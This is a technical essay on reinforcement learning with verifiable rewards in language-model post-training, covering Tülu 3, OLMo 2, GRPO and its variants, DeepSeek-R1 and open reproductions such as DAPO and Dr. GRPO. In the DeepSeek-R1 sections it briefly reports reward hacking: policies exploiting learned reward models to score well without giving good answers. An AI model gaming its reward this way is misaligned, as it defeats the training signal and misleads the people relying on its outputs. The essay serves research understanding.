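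### Did RLVR help more at 405B?

Ai2 announced the 405B model in *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek V3* (2025) and reported that RLVR had raised MATH scores more at this size than at 8B or 70B. It compared this result with findings in the DeepSeek-R1 report. Ai2 (2025) repeated the claim in its February newsletter. The increase from DPO to RLVR was much larger at 405B, but including the SFT scores changes the comparison.

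| Model | MATH after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Change from DPO | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 | +12.2 |
| 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +0.7 | +9.3 |
| 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | +7.4 | +3.9 |

DPO raised MATH scores by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, but lowered them by 3.5 at 405B. Almost half of RLVR's 7.4-point gain at 405B therefore made up for that loss. Lambert and colleagues were surprised that the score rose by more than 5 points within the first 25 RLVR updates. It may have risen so quickly partly because the model was recovering a skill it already had.

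The combined gain from DPO and RLVR over SFT gets smaller as the models get larger. Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain this, because the two stages removed 18 percent of the 8B model's errors on MATH, 20 percent of the 70B model's and only 11 percent of the 405B model's. The gain from RLVR alone doesn't increase steadily with size, since the 70B model gained less than the 8B model. The claim about scale depends on a single run of the largest model.

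The 405B model also trained only on MATH prompts, which made up just a quarter of the prompts for the smaller models. Its 75 updates used 1,856 answers each, or about 139,000 answers to MATH problems. The 70B run was set to use 400,000 answers, of which about 100,000 would have been for MATH, and Ai2 released a checkpoint from before the end of the run. So the 405B model trained on more MATH answers, and no other tasks affected its updates.

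Ai2 reports that training on MATH alone worked better for the 405B model, while smaller models benefited from more varied data, and suggests that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that require specialized data. Lambert and colleagues give more practical reasons for using only MATH: the 405B model was already close to the maximum on GSM8K, and constraint prompts hadn't helped much in early runs. The 405B model's IFEval score still rose from 85.0 to 86.0 without any training on constraints. The 8B model had gained only 1.3 points after training on almost 15,000 constraint prompts, which is another reason to doubt that those prompts had much effect on IFEval.

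It is unclear how many passes the 405B run made over each batch of answers. The paper lists one, but Ai2's released command sets four. Extra passes train the model more on the same answers, which could affect how much it improves.

A fair comparison would train all three sizes on MATH alone, with the same number of answers and passes, and test them after a fixed number of updates instead of picking the best checkpoint. Each size would need a suitable learning rate, since the 70B model may have gained little because its rate was too low. Starting each size once from its SFT checkpoint and once from its DPO checkpoint would separate new improvement from recovery after DPO. Running several random seeds would show whether the differences are reliable, and adding a second math benchmark would show whether they extend beyond MATH.

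Other groups could run the 8B and 70B part of this comparison, which needs less compute than the 405B part, because Ai2 has published the MATH prompts and the SFT and DPO checkpoints. If the two smaller models also gained about 7 points from MATH-only training, the training data would explain the result better than model size would. If they still gained only a point or two while the 405B model improved substantially from its SFT checkpoint, Ai2's claim would have much stronger support.

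## OLMo 2 and the removal of the value model

Even with Ai2's checkpoints, nobody outside Meta can check what Llama 3.1 had learned before Ai2 started training it. If Meta's pretraining data contained GSM8K problems, part of a later gain on GSM8K might come from bringing out what the model had already learned from them. Ai2 also applied the recipe to OLMo 2, a family of models it had pretrained itself. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the weights, the full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

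### What OLMo 2 had already practiced

OLMo 2's pretraining data included problems from GSM8K. Pretraining had two stages. The first used about 3.9 trillion tokens for the 7B model, more than 95 percent of them from web pages. The second, which Walsh and colleagues call mid-training, took 5 to 10 percent of the compute and used selected web pages, reference works and 10.7 billion tokens of math. The math included GSM8K's training set, copies of its problems with different numbers, and about 6.5 billion tokens of synthetic problems in the same style. The 13B model is an average of four copies that went through mid-training separately, each training on the math data at least twice.

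In one trial, this practice raised a 7B model's score on a sample of 200 GSM8K test questions from 28.5 to 63.5 percent. The model had finished the first stage of training and was then trained on another 576 million tokens, about a third of them math. RLVR later added 2.5 points to the finished 7B model's GSM8K score, using training questions that the model had already seen with worked solutions. The same could be true of Llama 3.1, but outsiders can check this only for OLMo 2.

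### The recipe at 7B and 13B

Ai2 released the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models in November 2024, the same month as Tülu 3. The post-training team again included Lambert, Ivison and Shengyi Huang, and they kept Tülu 3's three stages. For SFT, Walsh and colleagues tried leaving out the multilingual examples, since OLMo 2 isn't meant to be multilingual, but the average score fell by about half a point. For DPO, they took answers only from models whose licenses permit this use, and again used GPT-4o to grade them.

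The training settings needed more adjustment than the data. In trials of SFT and DPO, Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Llama 3.1. The difference was small in the RLVR stage, where the 7B model used 4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Tülu 3 8B, and the 13B model used the same rate as Tülu 3.

Ai2 trained the 13B model with RLVR three times. After the first run, on the usual mixture of GSM8K, MATH and constraint prompts, the model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version. Ai2 then trained it on GSM8K alone and finally on MATH alone, reinitializing the value model from the reward model for each run. The GSM8K score rose in both extra runs.

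| | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 7B, RLVR | 13B, SFT | 13B, DPO | 13B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| MATH | 25.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 29.5 | 35.2 | 39.2 |
| IFEval | 66.9 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |

RLVR helped these models more than it had helped Tülu 3, and scores on the seven benchmarks it didn't target also rose slightly, by a net total of 2.1 points at 7B and 3.0 at 13B. But the 13B model's larger gain is partly because Ai2 kept training it on whichever benchmark looked weak. The test questions were new to the model, but Ai2 used its scores on them to decide what to train it on next.

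### Group relative policy optimization

Up to this point, Ai2 had used PPO with a value model for RLVR. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model by sampling several answers to each question and comparing them with one another.

For a question x, the policy writes a group of G answers, y₁ to y_G, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

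where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. Averaged over questions, the quantity to maximize is

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min(ratio · Aᵢ, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KLᵢₜ ]

The first sum runs over the answers, and the second runs over the |yᵢ| tokens of each answer yᵢ. The ratio and the clipping come unchanged from PPO.

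Suppose the policy answers the question about Beth's cookies eight times and gets it right twice. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages of the two correct answers add up to the same magnitude as those of the six wrong ones.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
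|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing about the question from that group. The standard deviation is then also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. This happens often. If the policy solves a question 1 percent of the time, it gets all eight answers wrong in 92 percent of groups. Later work discarded such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

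Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so Tülu 3's reward of 10 for a correct answer would give the same advantages as a reward of 1. It also gives hard questions more weight. With large groups, a question that the policy solves 1 percent of the time has about a tenth of the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with a fiftieth under the plain average reward. TRICE had aimed for a stronger version of this effect by maximizing log p.

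The KL term also works differently from the one in PPO. For each token, GRPO computes

ρ − log ρ − 1, with ρ = π_ref/π

where π_ref and π are the probabilities that the reference model and the policy give to that token. If the policy has raised a token from 0.2 to 0.4, ρ is 0.5 and the penalty before multiplying by β is 0.19. If it has lowered the token from 0.4 to 0.2, ρ is 2 and the penalty is 0.31. The plain log-ratio would be +0.69 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. Both versions have the same average over tokens drawn from the policy, but this one never goes below zero.

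PPO for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps the two separate. If GRPO subtracted it too, eight correct answers would get slightly different rewards because their KL penalties differ, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation would turn these differences into full-sized advantages.

GRPO does not identify which part of an answer was responsible for the result. If a solution contains a mistake and then corrects it, the mistaken step gets the same credit as the correction. The factor 1/|yᵢ| also divides each answer's weight evenly among its tokens, so a token in a wrong answer of 800 tokens counts a quarter as much as one in a wrong answer of 200. In 2025, researchers challenged both this factor and the division by the standard deviation.

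### DeepSeekMath used a learned reward

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), a paper on a 7B math model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They objected to the value model for two reasons. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It also has to predict a value at every token, although the reward model usually scores only the last one, which makes accurate predictions hard to learn.

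DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO, the algorithm that most later RLVR used, but the paper isn't an example of RLVR because its rewards came from a reward model. Shao and colleagues trained that model on solutions that a rule had judged by their final answers, so the check influenced the policy only indirectly. They argue that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, because these usually learn from comparisons.

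The training used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 answers per question and a β of 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark not included in the reinforcement learning data. The policy was updated only once per batch, so clipping had no effect.

Shao and colleagues also compared GRPO with a simpler online method that used the rule directly, training on all correct answers with equal weight and ignoring wrong ones. GRPO did better in a test with a 1.3B model. But GRPO also made low-scoring answers less likely, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learned reward was better or worse than the rule. Running GRPO with the rule's 1 or 0 as its reward would have isolated this difference.

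In another experiment, they kept retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers. This improved the results considerably, mostly in the first round. An answer key needs no such updates, which is one practical reason to expect GRPO to work at least as well with a verifier.

### Simpler methods from RLHF

Also in February 2024, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere questioned whether ordinary RLHF needs a value model in *Back to Basics*. They thought PPO solved a problem that finetuning doesn't have. Researchers developed PPO for policies that start out random, where a single noisy update can do lasting damage. A pretrained and finetuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are much less erratic.

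They went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole answer as one action and updates the weights in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward after the KL penalty and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far in training. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers per prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. With two correct answers out of eight and no KL penalty, a correct answer gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. These numbers are GRPO's advantages before the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by 8/7. The two methods share their central idea, although RLOO has no clipping and keeps the KL penalty in the reward.

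Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on the Reddit summarization task and on Anthropic's HH dialogue data, with GPT-4 choosing between each model's answer and a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B: wins (%) | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B: wins (%) | Dialogue, Llama 7B: wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, average reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
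| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The PPO results look too weak for the size of these gaps to be reliable. On dialogue with Llama, the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. The PPO run seems to have gone wrong, and a better-tuned PPO might have lost by much less, or not at all.

Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments inside PPO are more informative. The smoothing parameter λ determines how much PPO relies on the value model. At λ = 1, the advantage uses the reward that actually followed, and the value model supplies only the baseline. At λ = 0, the advantage depends on the value model's prediction one token later. They tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the training reward rose with each increase. They also found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and that removing clipping did no harm.

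### How the value model can matter and still be dispensable

*Tulu 3* seems to provide evidence against removing the value model. How the value model was initialized affected the results, and Ai2 concluded that the value model plays an important role in RLVR. But the experiment compared two value models and didn't include a run without one.

A value model can have a large effect on the results because it does damage when it works badly. In Tülu 3, most tokens in a long answer got nearly all their training signal from the value model's predictions, so poor predictions made the signal misleading. A better initialization reduces this error, and so does removing the value model.

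The group also replaces the value model's most basic function, estimating how likely the policy was to succeed. GRPO gets this estimate from the other answers in the group. Tülu 3 could not do this because it sampled only one answer per prompt.

GRPO drops the value model's judgments of individual steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues' findings suggest that this loses little, since their PPO value model picked the best next step hardly more often than chance. But their own method, which estimated the value of each step by sampling, beat GRPO. Shao and colleagues similarly got better results when a reward model scored each step than when it scored only the whole answer. So accurate judgments of individual steps do help, but the usual value model doesn't provide them.

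Ahmadian and colleagues go further and argue that assigning credit within an answer is unnecessary in RLHF. Their evidence comes from summaries and short replies, typically 50 or 60 tokens long. A long math solution has many more places to go wrong, so the argument may not carry over to RLVR.

### Tülu 3.1: a new algorithm and many new settings

Ai2 released Tülu 3.1 8B on February 12, 2025. It started from the same DPO checkpoint as Tülu 3 8B and trained on the same prompt mixture, but with GRPO. Removing the value model saved a lot of memory, since training an 8B value model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 128 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte GPU holds. The released command uses one machine with eight GPUs, six for training and two for sampling.

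Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, the model's download page, credits the improvement to GRPO and "further hyperparameter tuning". The tuning was extensive.

| Setting | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Answers per prompt at each visit | 1 | 16 |
| Answers per batch | 224 | 768 |
| Total answers | At most 100,000 | 1,474,560 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1, split into two updates |
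| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷, falling | 5 × 10⁻⁷, constant |
| β | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Reward for an unfinished answer | −10 | 0 |

The two values of β aren't directly comparable, because GRPO normalizes away the scale of the reward, while PPO's penalty was weighed against a reward of 10. The most important difference is probably the number of answers. Both models trained on the prompts about three times, but Tülu 3.1 trained on roughly 15 times as many answers and made about twice as many weight updates.

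| | 8B, DPO | Tülu 3 8B (PPO) | Tülu 3.1 8B (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.8 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 81.2 |
| Average of twelve benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

The MATH score rose 5.8 points above the DPO checkpoint's, compared with a 1.7-point rise with PPO. Eleven of the twelve scores were higher than Tülu 3's, and safety was lower. *Tulu 3* lists two BIG-Bench Hard scores for the old model, 3 points apart, so some of the improvement may come from differences in testing. If Ai2 tested the new model in the way that gave the higher score, the new model did not improve on that benchmark, and the gain in the average is about 1.2 points instead of 1.5.

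The gain on MATH is too large for this explanation, but it isn't evidence that GRPO is the better algorithm, because a PPO run on 1.5 million answers might have closed much of the gap. Tülu 3.1 does show that RLVR could improve the 8B model more than Tülu 3 had suggested, and that it could do so without a value model.

### OLMo 2 32B drops the reward model

Ai2 announced OLMo 2 32B a month later, on March 13, calling it the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Ai2's release post, *OLMo 2 32B*, the team trained the model much like Tülu 3.1, using GRPO on GSM8K, MATH and constraint prompts. The run used 16 answers per prompt and a β of 0.1. OLMo 2 1B was also trained with GRPO.

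Walsh and colleagues note that the 32B model needed no reward model for RLVR because they had switched to GRPO. For Tülu 3 and the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models, RLVR had used the reward model only to initialize the value model, which GRPO does not use. Learned judgments still shaped the 32B model before RLVR, since GPT-4o's grades determined which answers DPO would favor.

| | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | 32B, RLVR |
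|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 85.7 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 35.9 | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| IFEval | 72.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| Safety | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 |

The three trained skills improved by a total of 6.6 points, but the average didn't change because the safety score fell by 6.0. Comparing these results with the 13B model's doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO, because Ai2 had also changed the finetuning data. It removed examples that mentioned a date cutoff and kept synthetic math problems only if a majority of five sampled solutions agreed on the answer.

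Safety scores fell more in the GRPO models than in the PPO models. Compared with their DPO checkpoints, Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B both lost 6.0 points and OLMo 2 1B lost 2.3, while none of the PPO models lost more than 1.7. A weak KL penalty can't be the whole explanation, since β was ten times as high for the 32B model as for Tülu 3.1. Longer training without any safety prompts is a more likely cause, at least for Tülu 3.1. Ai2 released intermediate checkpoints from the 32B model's RLVR run, so other researchers can measure when its safety score began to fall and whether its math scores were still rising then.

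## 2025: open reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 and the software they used

Two months after Tülu 3, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on checked answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way without prior supervised finetuning. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, combined the same kind of training with supervised finetuning and learned rewards for general helpfulness. DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data. Within days, other groups began trying to reproduce the result, often with RLHF software.

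### Reinforcement learning from the base model

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, September 2025), the team skipped SFT because it suspected that imitating human solutions would limit what the model tries. Those solutions often leave out how people checked their work or went back to fix a mistake.

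A pretrained model doesn't necessarily answer a question, so DeepSeek put each question into a template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own pair of tags. DeepSeek trained the model with two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was based on comparing a math answer with the key or running a program on test cases. The format reward was based on whether the reasoning was between the right tags, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

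R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high school contest with whole-number answers, and the 2024 edition has 30 problems. The model's answers also grew steadily to thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length, and they increasingly included checks and second attempts. Part of the growth depended on the length limit. When DeepSeek raised it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, both accuracy and length jumped.

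DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, long training leads to reward hacking, where the policy finds answers that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model, as it had done for DeepSeekMath, would also have taken more compute and complicated the process. DeepSeek's earlier wording, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), was slightly weaker and said that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking". The revised text calls such models susceptible to it.

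### Preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It met all the constraints in only 46.6 percent of IFEval prompts. DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps to fix this:

1. Finetune the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, after human annotators and another DeepSeek model had rewritten them in a more conversational style.
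2. Run reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. Sample new solutions, keep the good ones, and finetune on them together with examples of writing and other general tasks.
4. Run reinforcement learning again, with rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones.

The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the answers easier to read.

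For the last stage, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged for helpfulness, and another on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. It used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the policy began to exploit them when trained with them for longer.

The last step raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers, from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark judged by a language model, from 75.6 to 92.3. AIME accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, about half a problem. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from R1 fitting the judge better, because DeepSeek-V3 used Arena-Hard's prompt format to judge the training pairs. Still, R1 owed much of its quality as a chatbot to finetuning and learned rewards.

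### How R1-Zero differed from Tülu 3

| | Tülu 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of RLVR | DPO checkpoint | Pretrained model |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Answers sampled in training | At most 100,000 | About 5.3 million |
| Longest answer allowed, in tokens | 1,024 for GSM8K, 2,048 for MATH | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Checked tasks | Math, constraints on the text | Math, code, science, logic |

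R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The largest Tülu 3 model had trained on only 139,000. DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's training as 1.6 passes over the data, which would mean about 208,000 questions, but its list of reasoning prompts for reinforcement learning adds up to only about 80,000.

R1-Zero solved 95.9 percent of MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, while Tülu 3 405B solved 67.3 percent of MATH. But DeepSeek also had a different pretrained model, harder questions and answers long enough to contain several attempts, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

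RLVR was a short last step in Tülu 3, but in R1 it was the main step, and the other stages supported it. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on OLMo 3, says that SFT went from being generally useful to mainly preparing a model for reinforcement learning, and that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes.

No direct evidence links R1 to Tülu 3, and what DeepSeek has published points to its own earlier work. The contributor list in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO, writing the first version and introducing rule-based rewards for math. *DeepSeekMath*'s first seven authors, including Song, are all core contributors to R1. *DeepSeekMath* had also tried training directly on the results of a rule-based check in February 2024, nine months before Tülu 3. The contributor list doesn't date Song's introduction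 of rule-based rewards, so Tülu 3 may have had some influence. But the two months between Tülu 3 and R1 would have been a short time to adopt another group's recipe and train a model of this size.

### The first reproductions

The earliest reproductions were small. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models, which are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model has to combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 6 as (6/2) × (3 + 5). A program can check any proposed solution by calculating the result, so the puzzle needs no answer key. The released example trains a 3B model on two GPUs with veRL, an RLHF package. The project was online by January 24, four days after R1.

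*Mini-R1*, a tutorial inspired by Pan's experiment, used the same puzzle with the GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL. The trainer was so new that *动手复现 DeepSeek-R1-Zero 顿悟时刻*, a guide from ByteDance's cloud service Volcengine, told readers to install TRL's development version. The same guide describes Open R1, Hugging Face's reproduction project, as containing code for data generation, SFT and GRPO. Open R1 therefore covered more of the R1 recipe than projects that copied only R1-Zero.

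SimpleRL-Zero used mathematics instead of puzzles, training a 7B model with PPO on 8,000 MATH problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) extended this work to ten base models.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) aimed for a much larger scale. It used PPO with a simple rule-based reward and no KL penalty. DeepSeek had also applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, which gave other groups a target on a base model they could download. Open-Reasoner-Zero beat this model on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after a tenth as many training steps. (A step can cover any number of answers, so this doesn't mean a tenth of the compute.)

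Open-Reasoner-Zero's success shows that R1-style training doesn't require GRPO, but that success depended on changing PPO's smoothing parameter, λ. Tülu 3 had set λ to 0.95, which made the training signal for early tokens depend on the value model. Open-Reasoner-Zero set it to 1, which passes the full reward back to every token. When DeepSeek tested both values on MATH with a 16B model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly as well at 1. Ahmadian and colleagues had already found that training reward rose with λ in RLHF.

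Two papers from March 2025 modified the GRPO algorithm. *DAPO* (2025) came from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues called their version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

| Project | Base model | Algorithm and framework | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 | Reinforcement learning in veRL | Answers grew longer in training on a number puzzle |
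| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5, 7B | PPO | Answers grew longer with only 8,000 training problems |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO with λ = 1 | Beat DeepSeek's 32B run in a tenth of the steps |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Modified GRPO in veRL | 50 percent on AIME 2024, against 47 for DeepSeek's 32B run |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Modified GRPO in Oat | 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs |

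All five started from Qwen2.5, which turned out to be an unusual base model, and this led to disputes about what the models had learned from training. Other groups kept increasing the scale, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters.

### How veRL replaced the reward model with a function

veRL began as research software for RLHF. Sheng and Wu (2024), in *HybridFlow*, describe RLHF as a flow of data between steps such as generating answers, scoring them and updating the policy. Each step is a large program spread over many GPUs, so passing data from one step to the next means that many GPUs have to send different pieces to many others. Earlier packages gave each GPU its own controlling program, which made the flow hard to change. HybridFlow uses one central program to coordinate the steps and separate controllers for the work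 inside each of them.

Sampling and training work best with the policy's weights divided among the GPUs in different ways. OpenRLHF had given each job its own GPUs. HybridFlow instead rearranges the weights when switching between the two, without storing a second copy.

Replacing the reward model in such a system is simple because the rest of the loop uses only one number per answer. The scoring step instead calls a function with the model's answer and the answer key, and the code that computes advantages and updates the policy can stay the same.

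DeepSeek's in-house framework has a similar structure. One module loads the reward and reference models, and another applies the rules through a common interface for answer matchers, format checkers and programs that run code. The rules use no GPU memory, but running code can be slow, so DeepSeek runs the rule module in parallel with the other modules.

The change in reward also let developers drop most of the networks that had made RLHF so demanding. With a verifier and GRPO, training needs only the policy and the reference model, and without a KL penalty it doesn't need the reference model either. But longer answers soon used up the freed memory. DAPO allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, almost 400 times the limit in the summarization replication by Huang and colleagues.

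### What DAPO had to change

The DAPO team first ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30 percent on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47 percent on the same base model. They suspected that the R1 report had left out important details, and they added five changes, one after another.

| Change | AIME 2024 after adding it (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore unfinished answers | 36 |
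| Allow larger increases in probability | 38 |
| Penalize answers close to the length limit | 41 |
| Give every token in a group the same weight | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The gains depend on the order in which the team added the changes. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller gains amount to less than one problem, although each score is an average over 32 attempts at the test. The team doesn't report repeated training runs for each row. The overall 20-point improvement is much more convincing than the ranking of the individual changes.

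Ordinary GRPO penalized unfinished answers like wrong ones, so a sound solution could lose its reward just for exceeding the length limit. Leaving unfinished answers out of the loss made training more stable. The team then added a penalty that grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

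The second change addressed a loss of variety. In early runs, the answers to a question soon became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. The usual clipping limit makes this worse because it applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, which lets the rare token rise to 0.0128 instead. The difference compounds, so after ten batches at the limit, the token would reach a probability of about 0.12 instead of 0.06.

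The last change had the largest effect. Groups of answers that all earn the same reward provide no training signal for GRPO, and they become more common as the policy improves. The DAPO team kept sampling until each batch contained 512 questions with both right and wrong answers. This requires generating more answers per step, so DAPO's claim to have beaten DeepSeek's 32B run in half the steps doesn't imply that it used half the compute. DAPO reports that total training time hardly changed, because most of the sampling time is spent waiting for the few longest answers.

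DAPO also changed the questions to make answers easier to check. One problem originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. A language model rewrote the question to say that the answer has the form k − m√n and to ask for k + m + n, which is 19. All 17,000 problems in the resulting set have whole-number answers, so the verifier rarely has to parse notation.

### Why long wrong answers got off lightly

Liu and colleagues questioned whether increasing answer length was always a sign of better reasoning. They showed that GRPO's division by answer length can by itself encourage long wrong answers.

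Suppose the policy gets two of eight answers right, so every wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. One wrong answer has 500 tokens and another has 2,000. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, here 2,000, instead of by the answer's length. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a wrong answer's advantage is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

| | Wrong answer, 500 tokens | Wrong answer, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
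| GRPO, weight of each token | −0.00116 | −0.00029 |
| GRPO, weight of the whole answer | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO, weight of each token | −0.000125 | −0.000125 |
| Dr. GRPO, weight of the whole answer | −0.0625 | −0.25 |

If both answers contain the same useless sentence, GRPO discourages it four times as strongly in the short answer, while Dr. GRPO discourages it equally in both. Dr. GRPO's numbers are smaller throughout, but a higher learning rate can make up for that. When answers are correct, GRPO reinforces the tokens of a short answer more strongly than those of a long one. It therefore favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a matching pattern in a related finetuning method, where training on both right and wrong answers led to longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

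Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had stopped improving much. With Dr. GRPO, length leveled off and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, while accuracy was about the same. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated an experiment with Dr. GRPO and found the same performance trends as with GRPO.

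It is unclear how much this bias contributed to the increasing length of R1-Zero's answers. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a single unit and shows no division by length, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

DAPO addresses the same problem differently. It divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in a group counts equally, however long its answer is. But tokens still count for less when the group as a whole is longer, which Dr. GRPO avoids by dividing by a constant.

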